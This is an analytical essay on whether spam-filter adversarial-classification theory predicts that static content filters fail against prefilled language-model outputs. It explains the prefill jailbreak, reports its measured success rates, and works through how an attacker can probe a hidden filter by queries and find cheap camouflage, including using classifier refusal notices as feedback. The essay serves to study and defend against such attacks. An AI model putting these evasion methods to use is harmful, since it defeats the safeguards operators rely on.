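# Whether adversarial-classification results from spam filtering predict the failure of static content filters against prefilled model outputs

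## Static filters, prefilled outputs and the prediction to be tested

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers facing an opponent who alters items to get them misclassified. The field developed around email, where researchers showed from 2004 on that a spam filter could do well in its makers' tests and still lose most of its value once spammers designed their messages to evade it.

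Companies that offer large language models now face a related problem. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This training sometimes fails, so some providers also run a separate filter on the model's inputs or outputs. One known way to get past refusal is to write the opening of the model's answer, called a prefill, which the model then continues instead of declining. Do the spam results predict that a fixed filter will fail against text obtained this way? And does a filter that reads the request and the answer together have to account for the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed?

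### What a filter decides, and where it stands

A content filter gives each text a score s, with higher scores for texts that look more harmful, and blocks the text if s ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The score can be a simple weighted count of suspicious words, or it can come from a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless.

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the areas in which that model's safety classifiers can decline a request, including cyber harm and biological harm, and warns that benign work can also trigger the catch-all category.

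Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones, and when harmful exchanges are rare, each extra catch comes with many wrongful blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and that its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter stops 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of its blocks are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to catch the last five would block many more harmless exchanges, so designers cannot respond to every new trick by making the filter stricter.

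A static filter keeps the same rule and threshold while attackers respond to it. A filter of any quality can be static. Even a guard model with billions of parameters is static if nobody retrains it or changes its threshold.

The filter can run before the model and score the prompt alone. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe such an arrangement, in beta since August 2026, in which an enterprise customer's own security server receives each prompt and returns "allow" or "deny" before the model starts processing it. This placement saves the computation of answering blocked prompts, but the filter has to predict from the request what the answer would have contained.

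A filter placed after the model scores only the response. It doesn't have to predict what the model will write, but it lacks the context of the prompt. A column of figures or a reply such as "the second one, but warmer" can be innocent or dangerous depending on the question. A prompt-response filter scores the response together with the prompt; Anthropic calls its version an exchange classifier. Any filter that scores responses must either hold the answer back until scoring is complete or check the text as it appears and cut it off partway through.

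### How a prefill works

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Let x be the prompt and y_1, y_2, … the tokens of the answer. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. This is written P(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t stands for the answer's tokens before position t. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the answer and repeats the step.

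In a chat service, software lays the conversation out as one sequence, with markers that show whose turn it is. The last marker opens the model's turn, and ordinarily the model begins there with an empty answer. With a prefill, somebody has already placed k tokens after that marker. The model's first step is then to compute P(y_k+1 | x, y_1 … y_k), and it continues from there in the normal way. The prefill and the continuation together make up the prefilled output. The formula has no term for authorship, so a token that an outsider typed counts exactly as much as one that the model generated. *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide from the French developer Mistral, likewise explains that the model does not generate the opening but receives it as part of its input.

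*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to safety training that mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, testing each with safety training and in a "base" version without it. The safety-trained Llama model opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma model was just as uniform. The base models, which had not been taught to refuse, looked nearly safe when the researchers forced them to start with a standard apology. The share of instructions that drew harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

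Qi and colleagues also measured how the effect of safety training varied by token position. They took harmful answers to the same instructions, ran them through versions of each model with and without safety training, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model behaved much like the one without safety training. When Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from the safety-trained models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

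A proposed explanation for why models continue a harmful beginning has two parts. First, people who write example answers for training do not naturally write a refusal after a harmful beginning, so the model has no such example to imitate. Second, the later stage of training rewards or penalises answers that the model itself produces, and the model soon opens with a refusal nearly every time. It therefore rarely produces a harmful beginning or receives a penalty for what would have followed.

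A little arithmetic shows what a prefill does to such a model. Divide openings into refusing and complying ones, and assume that a refusing opening almost never leads to a harmful answer. Then the chance of a harmful answer is roughly

P(complying opening | x) × P(harmful continuation | x, complying opening).

Shallow training pushes the first factor close to zero but leaves the second high. With invented values of 0.01 and 0.5, the product is 0.005, or one harmful answer in 200 requests. A prefill supplies the complying opening, which sets the first factor to 1 and raises the rate to one in two without changing the model's weights.

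These measurements come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and developers have since improved their defenses. Qi and colleagues made a model more robust by training it on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. A different training method, from *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), cut the average success rate of prefilled openings across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for three of the models, so it must have averaged nearly 50% for the other two. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), a larger survey of models with public weights, found stronger safeguards in recent releases such as GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking, but no model that was fully robust. A filter behind one of these models therefore has to be designed for cases where the model fails to refuse.

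### Who can prefill

Most uses of prefilling are harmless. Anthropic's 2025 documentation recommended prefilling an opening brace to make the model return JSON, a data format that other programs can parse, without an introductory sentence. A bracketed character name kept the model in a role over a long conversation. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to open a block of code so that the model returns only Python. Mistral suggests prefills for keeping a model's answers in French, for avoiding long instructions and as a safety measure, since an opening that commits the model to a careful answer makes it harder for a user to talk the model out of its instructions. Mistral also notes that prefills can produce answers that the model would normally refuse.

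Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one with public parameters, can prefill it. On hosted services the provider decides, and several large providers have withdrawn the option. Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that all Claude models from 4.6 on return an error when a request ends with a partial answer for the model to continue. Anthropic explains there that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The explanation does not mention safety, although the list of former uses includes steering around unnecessary refusals. Older models still accept prefills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts one when its separate reasoning step is off, while Haiku 5.5 rejects one in every setting.

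Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns from requests to its latest Flash and Flash-Lite models. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that OpenAI's endpoints ignore a prefilled opening and begin a fresh answer, and that susceptibility varies widely among models that do accept one. Mistral and DeepSeek document the feature for their own services, and Huawei Cloud offered it in August 2026 for some of the models it hosts, including DeepSeek's. The big closed services are thus moving away from prefilling, but it is still routine for open-weight models and the companies that host them.

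A filter can be tested only where someone other than the attacker operates it, as on hosted services that accept prefills and filter the traffic. Open weights matter less to the question because a person who runs a model on their own machine also decides whether to use a filter, and has no need to evade one. The question still applies where a provider has disabled prefilling. Qi and colleagues point out that several other attacks work by making the same kind of compliant opening more likely, and a filter on the model's output has to handle the results of those attacks too.

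### What a spammer changes and what a prefill changes

A spammer writes the text that the filter reads, so every word the spammer swaps and every innocent sentence the spammer adds can lower the filter's score. A prefill instead acts on the answering model, making it more likely to comply. The model then writes the continuation, and a response filter runs only after that.

In the notation above, a spammer looks for an altered message z′ with s(z′) < τ. Someone who writes a prefill looks for opening tokens that raise the probability of a harmful continuation. That aim doesn't involve the filter's score s, so nothing in the procedure makes harmful text look harmless. If the model complies in plain words, the response filter receives the kind of text it was trained to catch. The prefill may make detection easier, because it can describe the harmful content that follows.

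The attacker must therefore get past two separate defenses, the model's refusals and the filter. The chance that harmful text reaches the attacker is P(model complies) × P(filter misses | model complies). If a prefill raises the first factor to 0.5 and the filter misses 5% of harmful responses, then 2.5% of attempts succeed. The filter's miss rate has not changed in this example, so a collapse in refusals does not by itself show that the whole system has failed.

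This separation is not complete. The 5% in the example is an average over the harmful responses used to measure the filter, and prefilled outputs may not resemble them. In ordinary use, a prefill can set the language, format and persona of everything that follows, so the person who writes it has some indirect control over the form of the text the filter will score. That control is much weaker than a spammer's, because the model generates the rest of the text and may drift from the prefill or return to a refusal.

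Mistral's sample code removes the prefill before displaying the answer, which is sensible for a developer who does not want the prefill to appear. A response filter placed after this step scores a text that is missing its first words. A prompt filter also misses the prefill if it reads only the user's message and not the partial answer sent with it. The operator decides which text a filter receives, so a prompt-response filter helps with prefills only if the operator includes the prefill in its input.

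### The prediction as four conditions

Because of this difference, the spam results do not transfer by analogy. They transfer to the extent that the circumstances in which spam filters failed also hold for filters on model output. The prediction is that a static filter will lose most of its value against prefilled outputs if four conditions hold:

1. The filter stays fixed while attackers respond to it.
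2. The attacker controls what the filter reads.
3. Changes that get past the filter cost the attacker less than success is worth.
4. The attacker knows, or can learn, how the filter decides.

The later sections present evidence on these four conditions from theory, laboratory experiments, spam filtering in daily use and contests with human attackers. All of this evidence needs to be read with care, because a filter can do badly on prefilled text for a reason unrelated to the prediction. Its training data may have contained no answers that begin this way. No attacker is adapting to the filter in that case, so its makers could repair the gap by adding examples. The spam results concern a different failure, which returns after the repair because the attacker adapts again. Tests of guard models on a fixed set of prefilled texts can reveal the first kind of failure but are weak evidence of the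 second.

Whether a filter stays fixed depends largely on who runs it. A guard model with public weights does not change after installation unless the person who installed it replaces it. Providers can revise their own filters at any time, and the documentation for recent Claude models shows that they do. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that this model runs a biology classifier in addition to the cybersecurity one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5 did. Those revisions arrived with new models. The interval between revisions matters to an attacker, as does whether a new method of attack stays useful long enough to justify the work of finding it.

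Prefilling least satisfies the condition that the attacker controls the filter's input. An attacker who uses only a prefill influences the response but does not write most of it. The attacker can also combine a prefill with other changes aimed at the filter. If that combination beats the filter, the other changes are responsible, so a fair test has to separate their effect from the prefill's.

Let c(z, z′) be the attacker's cost of replacing the original item z with z′, and let V be the value of success. The attack is worth making if the cheapest z′ with s(z′) < τ costs less than V. That alteration is the minimum-cost camouflage, a central idea in the game that Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues set out for spam in 2004. For a spammer, cost includes making the sales message harder to read. For someone who attacks a language model, it includes time, paid queries, closed accounts, and the detail lost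 when an answer is altered to pass the filter. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 that a safety classifier declines still counts against the customer's rate limits, and the customer also pays for some categories of refusal. These costs are small compared with losing an account, but they add up in an attack that needs thousands of attempts.

As for knowledge, anyone can download and study an open guard model. A provider's own classifier is hidden, but users can see its verdicts. A declined request to Claude Opus 5.5 comes back with a note that names the policy area. Honest developers need that information to deal with false positives, but an attacker can also use it to learn that an attempt failed and under which policy area. An attacker who starts out ignorant can therefore learn from failed attempts. This links the knowledge condition to the one on cost,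 because the less each verdict reveals, the more attempts the attacker has to pay for.

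## Theory: a game between a filter and an adversary who both count costs

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, introduced the formal model of spam filtering as a game. It first works out the spammer's best response to a static filter, and then how a designer who expects that response should adjust the filter.

### The two utility functions

A message x is a list of features x_1, …, x_n, such as whether each word of a vocabulary appears in it. Here x stands for the whole item that the filter reads, not for a prompt. The filter C returns "block" or "pass". The adversary A turns each spam message x into x′ = A(x), which may equal x. Legitimate senders don't alter their messages.

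The filter's designer assigns a value U_C to each pairing of verdict and true class, positive for a correct verdict and negative for an error. Reading feature i may also cost something, m_i. The filter's expected utility is

Σ P(x, y) [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ m_i ]

where y is the true class. The outer sum runs over all messages and both classes, the inner one over the features that the filter reads. The spammer's expected utility has the same shape:

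Σ P(x, y) [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

U_A(pass, spam) is the value to the spammer of a spam message that gets through, and U_A(block, spam) is the value of a blocked one, which is usually zero or negative. W(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′, written as c(z, z′) in the previous section. It is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and an unchanged feature adds nothing.

A spam filter needs negligible computation to read a message, but a guard model needs computation for every token it reads. An operator can save some of that computation by leaving the prompt or the prefill out of the filter's input. The attacker can then change the omitted text without affecting the filter's score, except through the model's answer.

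### The score and the gap

Dalvi and colleagues worked with naive Bayes, then the standard classifier for spam. It treats the features as independent of one another within each class, so that each adds its own amount to a score, the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam:

LO(x) = ln [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ ln [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legit)]

The filter blocks the message if the odds of spam exceed a threshold that follows from the designer's utilities:

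[U_C(pass, legit) − U_C(block, legit)] / [U_C(block, spam) − U_C(pass, spam)]

Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The threshold is then 11/2, or 5.5, so the filter blocks a message only if it is at least 85% likely to be spam. If a blocked legitimate message is worth −1,000, the threshold rises to 500.5 and the required probability to 99.8%.

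The gap is the score minus the logarithm of this threshold. The filter blocks any message with a positive gap, so the spammer has to bring the gap down to zero or below. A gap of 2.0 means the odds of spam are about 7.4 times the threshold.

### The cheapest camouflage

For each possible change to a feature, let ΔLO be the amount by which it lowers the score, and let δ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The minimum-cost camouflage of x is the solution of an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

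minimise Σ W_i · δ_i, subject to Σ ΔLO_i · δ_i ≥ gap(x)

with at most one change to each feature. The spammer uses the solution only if it costs less than the gain from passing, ΔU_A = U_A(pass, spam) − U_A(block, spam). Otherwise the message goes out as it is and the filter blocks it.

Suppose a spam message has a gap of 2.0 and the spammer could add three words. Word A lowers the score by 1.2 at a cost of 1, B lowers it by 0.9 at a cost of 1, and C lowers it by 2.1 at a cost of 3. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but together they lower the score as much as C does, at a cost of 2. The minimum-cost camouflage is therefore A and B, and the spammer adds them only if passing is worth more than 2.

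A slightly larger gap can raise the cost sharply. With a gap of 2.2, A and B are no longer enough, nor is C alone, and the cheapest combination that works costs 4. Lowering the threshold slightly has doubled the spammer's cost, but the filter will also block more legitimate mail.

With three words, the spammer can check every combination, but the general problem is as hard as the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round the score changes to whole steps, then find the lowest-cost way to achieve each total reduction by considering one feature at a time. When every added word costs the same, the spammer only needs to add the most innocent-looking words first.

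A lemma in the same paper shows that a message is not worth camouflaging if no single change lowers the score, per unit of cost, by at least the gap divided by the gain from passing. In the example, the most efficient change is A, at 1.2 per unit. A spammer who gains 1.5 from passing would need 2.0/1.5, or 1.33 per unit, and can give up without searching. With a gain of 1.8, the requirement falls to 1.11, which A meets, so the lemma no longer settles the matter. The spammer has to solve the program and still leaves the message alone, because the minimum cost of 2 exceeds the gain.

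### A filter that expects camouflage

A designer who can solve the same program can predict what spammers will send. Legitimate mail has not changed, so only the probability of seeing x′ in spam needs correcting:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes every message that a spammer would turn into x′. It also includes x′ itself if the spammer would send that message unaltered, either because it already passes or because any camouflage costs too much.

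Suppose the example has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages and equal penalties for both kinds of error, so the filter blocks any message that is more probable in spam than in legitimate mail. Let x′ be the message with A and B added, with P(x′ | legit) = 0.001 and P(x′ | spam) = 0.0009. Naive Bayes passes x′ because 0.0009 is less than 0.001. But suppose the original message x has a probability of 0.004 in spam and the spammer turns it into x′. Counting these altered messages raises the probability of x′ in spam to 0.0009 + 0.004 = 0.0049, which is 4.9 times its probability in legitimate mail, so the filter blocks it. If a blocked legitimate message had counted as −10, the required odds would have been 5.5 and x′ would still have passed.

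The example counts only one original message. Spam that already contains A needs only B, and spam that already contains B needs only A, so a full count would raise the total further. With a realistic vocabulary, there are too many possible originals to check them all. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by assuming that a spammer makes no unnecessary changes. If x′ would still pass the filter with one feature changed back, the spammer cannot have changed that feature, which rules out most candidates. They found that they could usually stop at the originals one change away from x′, which give a lower bound on the sum.

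The correction also creates a weakness. Naive Bayes blocks the original message x and the camouflage is worth its cost, so the model predicts that no spammer ever sends x unaltered. The corrected probability of x given spam is therefore zero, and the adjusted filter passes it. This helps honest senders whose mail looks like x, but a spammer who knows about the adjustment can get the original message through at no cost.

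### Equilibrium, and why it is hard to compute

Suppose x and x′ are the only two forms available. The spammer sends x′ against naive Bayes and x against the adjusted filter. The filter's best reply to x is naive Bayes again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and here it exists only if both players randomise.

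In equilibrium, the filter always blocks x. It is indifferent between blocking and passing x′ when x′ is equally probable in spam and in legitimate mail, which happens if the spammer camouflages 2.5% of the time, since 0.0009 + 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.001. The spammer is indifferent when the chance of passing, multiplied by the gain ΔU_A, equals the cost W, so the filter must block x′ with probability 1 − W/ΔU_A. With a cost of 2, that probability is 1/3 for a gain of 3 and 3/5 for a gain of 5. A designer cannot calculate this filter without estimating the attacker's costs and gains.

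The paper's Theorem 2.1 covers the special case in which every alteration costs the adversary either one unit or infinity, which makes it impossible. In that case, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof. John Nash had already shown that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so for a finite set of messages the useful part of the theorem is its limit on computing time. That limit is of limited practical help, because a vocabulary of 54 words, each present or absent, allows about 18 quadrillion messages, and the calculation requires the exact probability of each.

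Without the special cost structure, the problem is much harder. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages. A filter labels each of the 32 as spam or not, so there are about 4.3 billion possible filters. The number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best general algorithms for Nash equilibria take time exponential in the number of strategies. Using a weaker concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal, removes only that last exponential, so the time is still doubly exponential in the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues also object that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays perfectly, which real spammers do not. They therefore settled for a sequence of moves in which each side responds to the other's last one.

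Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes a related game that an efficient algorithm can solve completely. The attacker picks one attack from a finite list and receives its reward, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The attacker's only loss from camouflage is the lower reward of a more harmless-looking attack. In equilibrium the defender has to randomise, but needs only rules that compare the attacker's reward with a threshold. This reduces the rules to consider from every possible labelling of the list to roughly one per reward level. The attacker imitates the pattern of normal use, but only among the attacks with the highest rewards.

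This suggests that filters on model output should score a text both by how useful it would be to an attacker and by how suspicious it looks. The result depends on the defender knowing the reward of each attack and the distribution of normal behaviour.

### The assumptions, one at a time

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the filter and the spammer both know all the costs and utilities, and that the spammer also knows the probabilities the filter has learned. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice but thought that each side could make a rough guess. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call the assumption unrealistic for security, where opponents conceal information. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also considered it unrealistic for the spammer to know the filter perfectly, and studied attackers who must learn about it by testing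 it.

The harm done by a wrong guess depends on how the filter uses it. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the all-or-nothing prediction of what a spammer will do with a probability. In the running example, let p be the designer's estimate of the chance that a spammer turns x into x′. The adjusted filter blocks x′ if 0.0009 + 0.004p exceeds 0.001, that is, if p is above 2.5%. It blocks the original x as long as p stays below about 86%. For any estimate between those figures, the filter blocks both forms and no longer has the weakness that came from treating the prediction as certain.

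Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with spammers who could add at most one word. They varied the spammer's own estimate of the risk of being caught, which they considered the hardest quantity for a designer to assess. When the spammer behaved nearly as expected, the versions with fixed values and with probabilities did about equally well. As the spammer departed from expectations, the fixed-value version lost accuracy, while the version with probabilities stayed above 87% in every combination they tried. A designer who overstated the uncertainty also lost some accuracy.

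Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, are more pessimistic. They studied people who alter their features to get a favourable verdict, such as loan applicants, and a designer who must commit to one linear classifier without seeing how people respond. They proved that, for any two different cost functions of the kind they consider, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. That population is a worst case constructed for the proof, but errors can also be large in ordinary cases. If two classes are bell-shaped and their averages lie two standard deviations on either side of the boundary, a designer who knows the costs misclassifies 2.3% of cases. By the paper's formula, a designer whose estimate of how far people can shift their scores is off by two standard deviations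 misclassifies 25%.

Deliberately underestimating the cost of alterations does not help, because honest people who received the wrong verdict also alter their features, and the designer will misjudge them too. Legitimate senders in the spam model never alter their messages, but users of a chat service may well reword a harmless request that a filter declined. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result across a set of plausible costs.

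*The adversary does not know that the filter has adjusted.* The adjusted filter is the best reply to a spammer who still believes naive Bayes is in use. When that belief is false, a plain message can slip through. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's results in one scenario swung between two values without settling. The assumption is especially doubtful for a guard model with public weights.

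*The 2004 model assumes that the training data are untampered.* Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish evasion, in which attackers alter the items that a finished filter judges, from poisoning, in which they alter the data that train it. The model covers only evasion. A static filter is safe from poisoning after installation because it stops learning. Retraining it on recent traffic, the obvious remedy, would expose it to poisoning because that traffic includes text that attackers wrote. The assumption is therefore most secure for the filters that adapt least. It also requires the designer to have examples of malicious items in their original form, but spam collected from real inboxes already contains camouflage.

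As Dritsoula and colleagues point out, each player in the 2004 model adapts only once. This is a serious limit for designing a lasting defense, but it matters much less for the prediction about static filters, because a static filter doesn't change after the attacker adapts. The prediction needs only the spammer's half of the model, in which the attacker finds the minimum-cost camouflage and compares its cost with the gain. It requires that the attacker know the filter and that the costs be low enough, but not that the designer know those costs.

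### What W means for a prefill

In the spam model, x is the message the spammer would have sent without a filter, and x′ is the message the spammer sends instead. Someone who uses a prefill can't choose the response this directly, because the model writes most of it. The cost of changing x into x′ is undefined until we specify what the attacker changes.

| What the attacker changes | How the change reaches the filter | What the attacker gives up |
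|---|---|---|
| The prefill | Directly if the filter reads the prefill, otherwise through the continuation | Very little effort where a service accepts prefills; possibly some of the model's willingness to comply |
| The prompt | Directly in a prompt-response filter, through the answer in a response-only filter | The effort of rewording; possibly an answer to a slightly different question |
| The form of the answer | Through the response | Detail, accuracy, and the work of turning the answer back into something usable |

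The first row comes closest to the cost structure of Theorem 2.1. Changing the prefill has infinite cost on a service that rejects prefilled requests, as Anthropic does for its newer models. On a service that accepts them, the cost is that of typing a different opening. But the attacker may still be able to change the prompt on both services, so an infinite cost for changing the prefill does not make the minimum cost of camouflage infinite.

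Disguising an answer can make it less useful, as it does a sales message, so the form of the answer is the closest equivalent to the spammer's problem. An analyst can count that loss as part of W or as a reduction in the gain, but not both.

With the loss placed in the gain, let a stand for everything that the attacker chooses and G(a) for the value of the answer that results. If a blocked attempt brings nothing and carries no penalty, the expected payoff of one attempt is

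P(model complies | a) × P(filter passes | a, model complies) × G(a) − W(a)

where W(a) is the effort of departing from the attacker's original choice. Using invented figures, suppose that the original prefill gets compliance half the time, that the filter misses 5% of the results, and that a full answer is worth 100. The expected payoff is 2.5. A change in the form of the answer lowers compliance to 40% and the value to 60, but raises the filter's miss rate to 20%. The payoff before effort is now 4.8, so the change is worth making if it costs less than 2.3 per attempt. The filter's miss rate has quadrupled while the attacker's payoff has not even doubled. A study that reported only the miss rate would overstate how much the attacker had gained.

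The additive form of W is also a problem. When a spammer alters a message word by word, changing 50 words adds about 50 times as much to W as changing one. But a single sentence in a prefill or a request can set the language or format of the whole answer, which changes hundreds of words at once. The integer program does not describe this attacker's problem, and the filter can no longer rely on the lemma about messages not worth camouflaging, because the lemma assumes that each change adds its own amount to W.

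The gain from passing the filter, ΔU_A, also has to be reinterpreted for language models. In the 2004 model, the spammer always sends something and decides only whether to camouflage it, so a penalty for being caught raises ΔU_A and makes camouflage more attractive. If passing has a utility of 1.5 and being blocked has a utility of −1, ΔU_A is 2.5. Camouflage reduces the utility of the spammer in the example by 2, leaving −0.5, which is better than −1 but worse than sending nothing. Someone who risks a closed account for misusing a language model can also decide not to try, so a higher penalty deters them, provided that some attempts fail.

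Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, add this option to a later version of the game, along with costs that W leaves out. Their attacker pays once to prepare, pays again for every attempt, earns a reward for each success and may suffer a loss for each failure. Once the preparation is paid for, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

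(cost per attempt + loss from failure) / (reward + loss from failure)

With a cost of 1, a loss of 5 and a reward of 20, the attacker needs to succeed at least 24% of the time to break even. A spammer can spread the preparation cost over millions of messages, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful questions in a field, can spread it over many questions. An attacker who wants only one answer has to recover the whole preparation cost from that answer.

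Whether hardening a filter is worthwhile also depends on how the defender weighs each kind of error and how common attacks are. Samsinger and colleagues took published results for an image classifier whose hardened version was right on 87.3% of ordinary images, against 95.2% for the original. If both kinds of error count equally, hardening is worthwhile only when attackers control more than about 17% of the images. Harmful requests to a chat service are far rarer than that, so an operator who accepts more false positives in exchange for robustness must consider a missed harmful answer much worse than a wrongly blocked harmless one.

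Many tests of guard models on prefilled text leave W unspecified. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, for instance, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave guard models a user's query followed by a harmful prefill that did not change in response to the verdicts. A test of the game's prediction has to state what the attacker may alter. If only the prefill may change, the result measures how far an opening can steer the rest of the answer past the filter. If the prompt and the form of the answer may change too, the attacker has more ways to succeed, so the minimum cost can only stay the same or fall.

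## Theory: unknown filters, filters that commit first, and limits of computation

Dalvi and colleagues' game assumes that the spammer knows how the filter scores every message. A real attacker usually has to find this out by sending messages and seeing whether they are blocked. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages that takes, and how close the attacker can come to the minimal camouflage that someone with full knowledge of the filter could use.

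### Searching for one cheap item that passes

Lowd and Meek called this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker knows which features the filter uses but not how it weights them. The attacker can submit any item and learn whether the filter blocks it, which is called a membership query in learning theory. The attacker starts with one blocked item and one accepted item, such as a spam message and an ordinary email.

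A cost function a(x) measures what the attacker loses by sending x instead of the ideal item x*, the message that would sell best if there were no filter. In a linear cost function,

a(x) = Σ a_i · |x_i − x_i*|

where a_i is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Costs are uniform if every a_i is 1, and with yes-or-no features the cost is then simply the number of changes. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among all the items that the filter accepts, so it is the price of the minimum-cost camouflage. An attacker succeeds within a factor k by finding an accepted item that costs at most k times this minimum. The search counts as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting items.

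The attacker needs to find only one item that passes and differs little from the one they wanted to send, so they don't need a copy of the filter. They can leave most of the boundary between blocked and accepted items unexplored, and mistakes about items that differ a lot do no harm.

### Linear filters

A linear filter, such as naive Bayes, adds up weighted features and blocks an item if the sum exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that if the features are continuous, meaning that the attacker can change each by any amount, an efficient search gets within a factor of 1+ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero.

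The proof uses the fact that an attacker gets under the threshold at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the score must fall by 2.0. One feature lowers it by 0.5 per unit at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 0.8 per unit at a cost of 2. Using only the first takes 4 units and costs 4. Using only the second takes 2.5 units and costs 5, and any mixture costs something in between. The attacker therefore only has to measure the weights relative to one another.

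To do this, the attacker changes the blocked starting item into the accepted one, one feature at a time. At some step the verdict flips, which reveals a feature that matters. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range of that feature to find an item almost on the boundary. Starting near the boundary, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move before the verdict flips again. Features with heavier weights have to move less. Each measurement takes few queries, because every halving doubles the precision.

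Most spam filters of the time used yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, so the attacker can no longer change a message gradually until it reaches the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. If every feature change counts equally, an efficient search can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

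That search starts from the accepted email and lists every feature in which the email differs from the ideal spam message. It undoes a difference whenever the email still passes the filter without it. It also replaces two differences with a single new one whenever the result still passes, and it repeats both steps until neither can remove any more differences.

Suppose the score has to fall by 6, and the search stopped at seven changes although three would have been enough. Together, the three changes lower the score by at least 6, so at least one of them lowers it by 2 or more. Any six of the seven changes lower it by less than 6, because otherwise the search would have dropped the seventh. If those six are split into three pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 2. Replacing that pair with the change that lowers the score by 2 or more gives an item that still passes with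 only six changes, so the search could not have stopped at seven. The full proof also handles changes that appear in both sets.

These theorems show that hiding the weights of a linear spam filter can at most double the number of changes an attacker has to make, though it can also force the attacker to query the filter. If even the easiest camouflage takes more effort than success is worth, the attack fails whether or not the filter is secret. The theorems therefore support the prediction's condition on the attacker's knowledge for linear filters, but they don't settle its condition on the attacker's effort.

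A polynomial number of queries can still be large. When Lowd and Meek tried the search on filters trained on Hotmail messages, the median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. They expected an attacker who knows the field to need far fewer. Someone who loses an account after a few dozen refusals would need a supply of new accounts to complete even the shortest of these searches.

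### From linear filters to filters that read language

Lowd and Meek also described a filter that defeats every efficient search. It accepts exactly two items, one the attacker already has and one the attacker would prefer. Any other query returns "blocked" with no hint of where to look next, so the attacker can only guess, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of items to try.

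No mail service could use this filter, because it would block nearly all legitimate mail, but it rules out a general theorem that filters are easy to search. Linear filters are easy to search because each change has the same effect on the score whatever else the item contains, and an arbitrary filter need not have this property.

A guard model does not behave like that either. It is a neural network that reads words in order, and one sentence can reverse the effect of another, so weights that an attacker measured around one text may be wrong for the next. Uniform costs also fit language poorly, because an attacker can reword fifty words without changing an answer's meaning or ruin the answer by changing one. The factors 1+ε and 2 are therefore not proven for neural filters, and only experiments can show whether searching still works well against them.

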